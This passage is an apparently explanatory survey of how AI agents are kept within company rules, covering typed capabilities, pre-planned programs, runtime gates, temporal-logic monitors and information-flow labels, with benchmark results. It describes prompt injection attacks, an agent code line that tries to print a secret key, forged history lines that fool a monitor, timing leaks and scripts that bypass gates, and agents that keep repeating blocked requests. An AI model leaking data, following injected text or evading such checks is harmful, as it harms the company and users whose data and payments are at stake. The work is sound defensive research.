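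Like other static checks, a static check of the agent's code will reject some harmless programs. This is less of a problem with agents than with human programmers, because the model can use the error message to write another version within seconds. The company can also require the agent to write in a language that is easy to analyse.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked on checking code from untrusted sources long before language models. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed a way for a computer to run such code without trusting its source or monitoring its execution.

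1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The host derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program follows the policy. The host then checks that the supplier's proof establishes this formula.
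4. The host runs the program as often as it likes, without further checks.

The program in Necula's main example adds up the numbers in a list. Some of its instructions load values from memory, so the formula includes the condition that the program may read those addresses. The supplier states a fact about the stored values that holds at the start of every pass through the loop, and the proof shows that each pass preserves it.

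The supplier has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the host needs only a simple proof checker. An attacker who alters the program usually changes the formula, so the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* applies the method to mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another.

Necula compares safety proofs to types, which programming languages use to distinguish, for example, numbers from text. By checking types, a compiler establishes a simple fact about every run of a program without the programmer having to write a proof. Recent checks on agent-written code use types in this way.

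### Permissions recorded in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a server that runs code for agents. The agent submits Scala code, and TACIT compiles it. If the compiler finds an error, none of the code runs and the agent receives the error message. Otherwise TACIT runs the code, which can reach files, other programs and the network only through a library of approved functions.

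In most languages, the type of a function describes what it takes and what it returns. An experimental feature of Scala 3 adds the capabilities that the function may use. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes text (`String`), returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use `f`. The type `String -> Unit`, without the braces, is for pure functions, which use no capabilities. A pure function can calculate, but it cannot write to a file, send a message or print anything.

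TACIT uses pure functions to protect confidential data. When the agent's code reads a file from a folder the company has marked as classified, it receives the text in a wrapper called `Classified[String]`. The code cannot take the text out. It can only pass a pure function to an operation called `map`, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result.

In one test, an agent tried to use `map` to print a secret key:

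```
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }
```

Printing requires an output capability, here called `io`. The compiler infers that the function inside the braces has the type `String ->{io} Unit`. Since `map` accepts only functions without capabilities, the types do not match and the compiler rejects the code, whatever the key is and whether the agent wrote the line by mistake or because of a prompt injection. A function that counted the characters in the key would compile, but the count would be wrapped too.

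Agents often need to do more with a confidential document than count its characters. TACIT lets code send wrapped text to a second language model that the company trusts, such as one running on its own hardware, and the answer comes back wrapped. If the code prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The office assistant could get the user a summary of the salary file without the file or the summary entering its own prompt.

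The wrapper also suits R6, because a calendar tool that wraps the reason for each busy slot keeps that reason out of the agent's prompt.

File access is restricted in a similar way. The code requests a folder and supplies a block of instructions that may use it. The capability to access the folder is valid only inside that block. The code cannot keep the capability by returning a function that reads a file later, because the function's type would include the capability, and the compiler does not let such a value leave the block.

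The compiler guarantees that file access goes through TACIT's library, but it does not determine which files the code will open. A script may build a path from a supplier's name or copy it from an email, so the path may be unknown until the script runs. The library therefore checks each path when the code uses it, and raises an error if the path lies outside the requested folder. It also compares network addresses and the names of external programs with lists of permitted ones.

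Some features of Scala would defeat this analysis, such as reflection, which lets a program look up functions by name while it runs. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, 21 of the 99 papers that discuss their tools' limitations mention dynamic features such as reflection. TACIT avoids the problem by refusing to compile agent code that uses reflection.

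The guarantee depends on the compiler, the library and the software that runs the code. Machine-checked proofs exist for the core type system, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that the restricted version of Scala for agents provides everything they claim.

The library also has to match the company's rules. TACIT's standard file functions include `delete`, so a script that deletes invoices will compile. To enforce R1, the company has to remove that function and keep programs such as `rm`, which deletes files, off the permitted list. For R2, it could write a payment function that requires an approval object only the harness can create, so a script that pays without one would not compile. But ordinary types do not limit how often a script uses an object, so the payment function would have to reject any approval it has already accepted.

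### Tests of TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built a benchmark around a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to get the secrets, sometimes by posing as an administrator. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice on each model, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as ordinary text. The completion rates below cover the 120 trials with legitimate tasks.

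| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without wrapper | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Tasks completed, without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, most leaks came from the trials with malicious users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of those 11 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 8. The perfect scores with the wrapper are expected from the design, because the benchmark measures exactly the kind of leak that the types forbid. They are evidence that the implementation has no obvious hole, and the completion rates show that agents can do useful work with data they cannot see. Claude's improvement may be partly an artefact, since without the wrapper it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

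Writing Scala did not make the agents much worse at ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute these gains to the compiler's error messages and the more structured tool results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

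On τ²-bench, the agents had to rewrite between 0.32% and 7.93% of their snippets, depending on the model and the type of customer service. Those snippets needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to safety, such as forgetting that Scala gives the dollar sign a special meaning inside text.

### Fixing the type of the answer in advance

In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) place the request for code inside an ordinary program. A developer might write `agent[Int]("add up the printer's March invoices")`, where `Int` means that the answer must be a whole number. When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to fill the gap. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had written it there, so the code can use only the data and tools available at that point. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

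The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole, so an error it finds in one line keeps every line from running. In one example, the task is to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code, and the balance is still 100. A system that found the error only when returning the result would already have changed the balance.

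This protection covers only errors that the compiler can find. If a script pays three invoices and then tries to open a file outside its folder, the error occurs at runtime and the three payments are not reversed.

LACUNA can also put a model call inside the wrapper. With TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` without seeing the confidential text. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model to write more code once the text is available. The compiler checks the new code under the same restriction, so that code cannot send the text anywhere either.

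The extra flexibility seems to make the code harder to write. On 392 tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's snippets in the retail tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected only 3.2% in retail but 89% in telecoms, where most of the agent's turns made no progress. The safety guarantee holds however well the model programs, but it is less useful when the model programs poorly.

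### Writing the program before reading untrusted data

TACIT and LACUNA let an agent read a result and then decide what code to write next. If the result contains a prompt injection, the agent may follow it, though only within its permissions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents injected text from changing the sequence of steps by having a language model write the whole program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else.

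Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request and writes the program, but never sees the data that the program handles. The second reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot call tools or change the program. For "Pay the printer's March invoice and let them know", the program might be:

1. Read the invoice.
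2. Ask the second model to extract the amount and the account number.
3. Transfer the amount to the account.
4. Email the printer.

An instruction in the invoice to forward the salary file may fool the second model, but the program has no step that forwards anything. The attacker can still change the data, even without an instruction. If the invoice contains a false account number, the program will use it as planned.

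CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that labels each value with a record of where it came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they don't give access to a resource as capabilities usually do.) Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the tool's policy. For example, the company could require that account numbers come from its own supplier directory. These checks take place at runtime, even though the program is fixed early.

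CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this language still has features that make static analysis difficult, including types that the interpreter determines only at runtime. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

SPA takes a similar approach but does the data check before the run. Its plans have only six kinds of step, which retrieve stored data, call a tool, query the second model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. A static checker follows the data through the plan. Each tool limits how confidential its inputs may be and sets a minimum for how trustworthy they must be. The checker treats a value derived from several sources as having the confidentiality of the most confidential source and the trustworthiness of the least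 trustworthy one. If untrusted data decides which branch to take, the checker treats every step in both branches as depending on that data.

This check can block a payment to a false account number without reading the invoice, because the plan shows that the number will come from an untrusted source. It also blocks many legitimate payments. If the transfer tool requires every input to be trusted, the checker rejects the plan even when the assistant takes the account number from the company's directory, because the amount still comes from the invoice.

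Girrens and Wang measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. With the data check off, their agent completed 53.0% of the legitimate tasks, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. With the check on, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans. Fixing the plan in advance had apparently stopped most of the attacks, although Girrens and Wang did not test the same model as an ordinary agent for comparison. AgentDojo is also a weak test of the data check, because its attacks mostly inject instructions and rarely just alter a value.

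Part of the loss comes from SPA's deliberate choice to abandon a request when it rejects a plan. It doesn't let the model try again, so that neither errors nor tool results can influence a new plan. TACIT and LACUNA instead return errors to the model. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate trust requirements for each input, or adding a step that marks a value as trusted after an explicit check. Either change would let the assistant pay the printer without accepting an account number from a stranger.

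An attack can also come from data the agent saved earlier. In an example from SPA, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. SPA gives Tuesday's planner only a description of the saved data and keeps the data's original trust label, so saving the account number does not make it more trusted.

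### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

In Google Cloud's example, Jordan asks an agent to read new emails each morning and process what it can. No planner can list the steps before the agent reads the emails. *ActGuard* (2026) points out more generally that an agent's later actions depend on results it has not seen yet, so a complete plan can soon go out of date.

A plan can include branches written in advance for different cases. Jordan's agent might pay an invoice if an email contains one, offer a time if it contains a meeting request, and leave anything else for Jordan. A malicious email could then influence which branch runs but could not add a new one. However, the agent can't do useful tasks that the plan doesn't cover, and a strict data check such as SPA's may still reject the payment branch.

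An agent can also plan again after reading each result, but text injected into the result could then influence the new plan. In *ActGuard*, the agent predicts at each step which tools it might use next, and a later audit compares its actual choice with the prediction. An unpredicted choice is not automatically forbidden, because it may be a sensible response to new information. This runtime check lacks the guarantee that a fixed plan provides.

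Odersky et al. and Zhao et al. tested their systems on AgentDojo with two models that Debenedetti et al. had used for CaMeL. For each system and model, the table gives the share of tasks completed and how many of roughly 950 attacks succeeded.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
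| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

TACIT's completion rates are comparable to CaMeL's for banking, but not across all tasks, as Odersky and colleagues suggest. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 81.4% of the workspace tasks and TACIT 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL almost never completed a travel task. On these tasks, fixing the program in advance does not consistently lower completion rates compared with letting the agent adapt, and the choice of model can matter more than the design.

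The one attack counted as successful against TACIT is debatable. The attacker had planted a recommendation in the reviews for a hotel other than the one the user wanted. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

### What checked code can still do

Code that passes these checks can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that a snippet of the right type may use the wrong method, call the wrong permitted tool or return a plausible but false answer. An attacker can also persuade the agent to misuse a permission that the task requires. If a script is allowed to pay any supplier, the compiler will accept a payment to the wrong one.

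Some rules also depend on values the compiler does not have, such as the payment amounts in R4. Zhao and colleagues propose adding conditions to types, such as requiring a number to be within a given range. The type of a payment function could then limit the amount to at most $1,000, so every script would have to test the amount before paying. The daily total would still need a runtime check.

Confidential data can also leak through the time a program takes. Suppose a pure function loops for ten seconds if a salary exceeds $100,000 and otherwise finishes at once. The compiler accepts it because it prints nothing and uses no capability, but anyone who can time the program learns whether the salary exceeds $100,000. Twenty such tests with different thresholds can reveal any whole-dollar salary below $1 million. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, and SPA does not cover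 hidden channels in the underlying software either.

External programs are a wider gap, because the Scala compiler never checks them. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of commands, but the protection depends on which commands the list allows. An agent that is allowed to write files and run `python` can write a Python script and run it unchecked. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

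### Why shell commands resist checking

Many coding agents do most of their work through a shell, a program that runs text commands. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes how a shell transforms a command in stages before running it. Given `rm $DIR/*.pdf`, which deletes PDF files, the shell substitutes the value of the variable `DIR`, splits the result at spaces, and then replaces the pattern `*.pdf` with the names of matching files. If `DIR` is `scratch`, the command deletes the PDFs in the scratch folder, but if `DIR` is `scratch /contracts`, the shell splits the text in two and the command deletes the PDFs in `/contracts`.

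To predict the effect of a shell command, an analyser may need the values of its variables and the contents of a folder, both of which can change until the command runs. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to speed up shell scripts in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*. Their compiler alternates between running a script and analysing it so that it can use the current values.

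Most commands also start other programs. A reader can tell almost nothing about what `python report.py` will do from its text, since the script might read a file, delete it or send it to a website. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) lists this reliance on outside programs and data, along with variable substitution, among the reasons shell scripts are hard to predict.

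Some agent products let users block commands by their text, for example every command that begins with `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as protection against accidents only, because they apply to the tool call, not the processes it starts. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sandbox also covers those processes.

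Fully understanding a command may not be enough to decide whether to allow it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is allowed. To tell them apart, a monitor has to take into account the copy in between.

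## Checking each tool call against the run so far

Many rules, like the one that distinguishes the two identical uploads, need information that exists only once the run has started. A limit on a single payment depends on the call's arguments. R3 and R4 depend on earlier calls. Other rules depend on facts that the agent's tools supply, such as whether a ticket is refundable. A gate can check all of these rules if its information is correct and every relevant call passes through it.

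### The daily limit, payment by payment

The gate enforces R4, which allows at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient, by keeping a running total for each recipient each day. It handles a payment in four steps.

1. The harness passes the request to the gate before contacting the bank.
2. The gate reads the recipient k and the amount v from the call, gets the date d from a trusted clock, and looks up the total s(k, d). If there is no entry, the total is zero.
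3. The gate tests whether s(k, d) + v ≤ 1,000.
4. If so, the gate adds v to the total and the harness makes the payment. If not, the total stays the same and the harness sends the model a rejection with the reason.

Suppose the assistant requests three payments to the printer on 3 March.

| Requested payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
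| $500 | $400 | $900 | Allow | $900 |
| $300 | $900 | $1,200 | Block | $900 |

The assistant could still pay the printer $100 that day, or pay another supplier $300, because each supplier has its own total. On 4 March, the gate starts a new total for the printer.

A rule that considers each payment in isolation can enforce this limit only by forbidding all payments, because any payment it allows, however small, would add up to more than $1,000 if repeated often enough. An engineer can verify R4 in advance for a fixed workflow that the company runs once a day, with three payment steps capped at $333 each. But this workflow would forbid the $400 and $500 payments, which R4 permits.

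If the gate updated the total only after the bank confirmed a payment, two simultaneous requests for $600 could both pass. Updating the total on approval avoids this, but if the bank then declines the payment, the total is too high until the gate corrects it.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray gives a theorem about gates that receive reliable facts and control irreversible actions. In it, a rule P is the set of infinite action sequences that comply with the rule, and Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that can still continue into a compliant run. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts from outside sources, such as "this file is confidential". The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states plus some stored values and counters, and T specifies the tests the gate can apply to them. RA[T; Π] contains every set of finite sequences that a gate with such a memory can recognise using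 the facts in Π.

A gate enforces P if it is sound and transparent. As with edit automata, this means that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and that the gate never interferes with a run that already obeys it. For every rule that at least one run can satisfy, the theorem is:

A gate enforces P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

One direction is proved by constructing a suitable gate. If the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise the acceptable beginnings of a run, the gate can track the run and block exactly those actions that would make its beginning unacceptable. Everything that takes effect is then acceptable, and the gate never blocks an action in a compliant run.

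Conversely, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run x₁x₂x₃… breaks the rule, although each of its finite beginnings could still lead to a compliant run. Let an agent request these actions one by one. When it requests xₜ, the gate has the same information it would have in a compliant run that begins with x₁…xₜ, so to be transparent it must allow the action. It therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound after all.

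The gate's memory is also enough to recognise Good(P), because we can test a finite sequence by feeding it to the gate and checking whether the gate blocks anything. Transparency means the gate lets every acceptable beginning through, and soundness means it blocks the rest.

The proof has a gap because Ray's written definition of soundness counts only violations that appear after finitely many actions. R8 has no such violations, so a gate that allows every action would count as enforcing it. The theorem needs the stronger requirement that infinite runs also comply.

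R4 meets both conditions, since a violation is visible as soon as a payment exceeds the limit, and counters are enough to detect it. R8, which requires the assistant to eventually send a receipt after every payment, fails the first condition. A transparent gate has to allow a requested payment because the assistant may send the receipt next. But the assistant may then read files forever and never send one.

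If one receipt may cover several payments, an edit automaton can enforce R8 by holding the payments back until the receipt arrives. A gate cannot hold payments back, and Ray shows that substituting another action does not solve this. A different action would alter a compliant run, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible. Letting the gate decide at random does not help either.

### Triggers and conditions

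*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one of several languages developers can use to write a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a request to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses end the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

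Each condition is a Python function that can read the user's request and the run so far. For R4, a developer could write a function that adds up the day's payments to the recipient. This makes the language very flexible, but a bug in the function makes the rule unreliable.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 instructions to write and run risky code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs they did not flag, 58 were in two categories where the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories. The team then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

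The team based these rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, which makes a high detection rate easier to achieve. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For an agent controlling a robot, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

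### Rules that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler rules, which allow or forbid a tool depending on the call's arguments. The gate applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. These rules cannot refer to earlier calls. Instead, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, then revises it as results arrive.

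Those results may contain a prompt injection, so a solver compares each revised policy with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing that the current one blocks, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the email asks for a summary on Slack. Adding the Slack tool expands the policy and requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can restrict messages to that name without approval.

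This design handles R4 awkwardly. The model could lower the printer's limit from $1,000 to $600 after the $400 payment, and to $100 after the $500 payment. The solver would confirm that each change narrows the policy, but it would not detect if the model subtracted wrongly or failed to lower the limit. Restoring the full limit the next morning would also need approval.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The team approved every policy expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so it accounts for most of the protection.

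Yu and colleagues, who developed the competing NOMOS compiler, reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a 26-billion-parameter open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the account. A policy written from such a request cannot specify the right account, so the policies allowed payments to the attacker's account.

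### Rules about what influenced a call

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a gate whose rules can refer to the events that may have influenced a call. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. A version of R2 could look like this:

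```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), not Approved(a).
```

The gate denies action `a` if it is a payment and the rules can't derive an approval for it from the record. Other rules define what counts as an approval. Before deciding, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything the call may depend on. It then adds facts about the call's arguments and the user's verified identity, and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the call. Evaluating the Datalog rules always produces a decision, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts.

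The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that assess the side effects of drugs. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query the US Food and Drug Administration's database, and the approval was valid only for that agent's current session. A plain list of events might not make clear which session an approval belonged to, but the graph links each approval to its session. In 15 runs, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it, because blocked agents requested approval and tried again. The answers were correct in all 15 runs with or without FORGE.

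Within a single agent, the graph is much less precise. FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message in the prompt, so a malicious email counts as a possible influence on everything the agent does after reading it. This conservative approximation can lead to false blocks.

On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to an agent that already had a simple defence. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of its legitimate tasks, down from 83.7%.

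Datalog has no built-in concept of time. To enforce R4 with FORGE, a developer would have to handle the dates separately.

### Rules about time

Metric first-order temporal logic can express both the order of events and the time between them. In this logic, the requirement that an approval come before each payment is:

□ ∀p (pay(p) → ◆ approved(p))

The symbol □ means "at every moment", ∀p means "for every payment p", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". A developer can also add a time window so that, for example, an approval expires after 24 hours.

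*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless on their own. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting, paying or sending. They flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs.

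These figures are weak evidence about the value of temporal logic. The user in AgentDojo gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rule "no payment without approval" prohibited every payment. A list of risky tools would have produced the same results. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 52.5% of recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data, but the benchmark has no attacks to detect.

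A rule that did use the history, firing only if the recipient's account had not appeared in earlier account data, was more precise. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it fired on 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%. The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but the history rule also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700.

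### Four gates for an airline agent

Blocking a forbidden action can also help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the bookings ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

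Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand. Each one reads the booking database and blocks a change that breaks a particular rule. They later checked the blocks against the benchmark's reference solutions, counting a block as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change.

| What the gate requires | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
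| The agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes follow the airline's allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The main experiment ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 tasks. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% (from 74 to 105 of 250 runs), and the number of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 4 to 13. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that experiment.

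As in the NOMOS tests, the gates probably helped because a forbidden change also makes the task fail. The rejection message also explains the problem, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had used when writing the gates, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a test with a fifth gate added, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other gates raised success by 3 to 6 points, so some of them probably did more harm than good.

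Gates did not help with the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build the check into them.

Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which enforcement went much worse. It blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the airline experiment shows that the result is not inevitable. Even in that experiment, the agent failed all five runs of one task because it kept repeating a blocked request.

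### False facts and forged history

A gate should not rely on the model's own statements, since the model may be mistaken or following an attacker's instructions. The NOMOS gate therefore takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

In one of the airline tasks, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, which check the booking database instead of relying on what the customer says, and in at most one of 16 without them. But one of FORGE's airline rules depends on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which the gate can't verify because it isn't a fact in any database.

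Attackers may also be able to write into the history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows this with the rule about unfamiliar accounts. Adding one line that looked like an entry in the account data made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of such runs.

After the fix, the monitor accepted an account or address only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after this change, and detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool, or can forge a matching lookup, could still deceive the monitor.

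### Calls that bypass the gate

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the gate receives accurate facts and intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but a script that opens a network connection directly would bypass it. An engineer has to look for such routes before deployment and can use a sandbox to close them.

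Attacks can also succeed through the agent's final reply, because it is not a tool call. In the AgentDojo tests of FORGE with the simple defence, some attacks counted as successful even though FORGE had blocked every call they needed. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded these, all the remaining successes involved the text of the final reply.

The company also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate work. For R4, it would be safer to refuse payments until the gate works again.

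### Blocks that come too late

A gate may detect an attack only after several of its steps have taken effect. In the replay of successful AgentDojo attacks, the general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. For STAC attacks, in which the harmful step comes last, the rules fired before the final step in only 11.8% of cases and at that step in 61.5%. Blocking the final step in those cases would prevent the main harm but could not reverse the earlier steps.

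Enforcing R4 can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose the payments of $400, $500 and $300 were for three parts of an order that the printer will start only once it has the full $1,200. The gate correctly blocks the third payment, but the company has spent $900 and the printer has not started work. If the assistant had submitted all three payments in one script, with the amounts written out, a static check could have added them up and rejected the script before the first payment. When the requests arrive one at a time, the gate allows the first payment before the third has been requested.

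## Tracking confidential data and comparing runs

A gate can enforce R4 because every payment request includes its amount. R5, which forbids confidential content from reaching an address outside the company, is harder to enforce because the text of an email doesn't show where its contents came from. The assistant may have reworded a salary figure or put it in a table. Permissions don't solve this problem because, as Chong points out in *Language-Based Security*, access control can restrict who gets information but typically not what happens to it afterwards.

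To enforce R5, the harness can attach a label to each piece of data and update the labels as the data moves. Labels are not enough for R6, because the assistant can reveal why a slot is busy without passing on any labelled text.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning proposed the standard scheme in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where the data may go. The simplest version has two labels, public and confidential, and allows data to flow from public to confidential documents but not the reverse.

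Data derived from several sources gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. For example, public ⊔ confidential = confidential, where ⊔ is the symbol for the join. Some labels are not comparable. *Filament* (2026), which brings Denning's scheme to the programming language Rust, gives an example with the labels public, A, B and AB. Neither A nor B is more restrictive than the other, and anything derived from both gets AB.

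A label can also be a list of the people who may read the data, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the salary file, while Ben and Carla may read the budget. Only Ben may read a summary of both, because only he is on both lists. To enforce R5, the gate allows an email only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

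### Why one secret affects everything the agent writes later

In ordinary code, an analyser can often follow a value from one variable to the next. This doesn't work for a language model, because any token (a word or part of a word) may weakly affect any later one, as *GIF* (2026) points out. The cautious solution is to give each output the join of the labels of all n messages in the prompt:

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

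The harness adds each output to the next prompt, so the label can become more restrictive during a run but never less. Once the assistant has read the salary file, everything it writes, even a lunch order, is labeled confidential.

R3, which forbids all email after the assistant has read a confidential file, is a cruder way to prevent leaks. The table compares the two in three situations.

| Situation | Breaks R5? | Gate for R3 | Label check |
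|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the salary file and emails a summary to the payroll manager | No | Blocks | Allows |
| The assistant reads the salary file and emails a lunch order to an outside caterer | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| The user pastes a confidential paragraph into the request, and the assistant forwards it to a supplier | Yes | Allows | Blocks, if the user's message has the right label |

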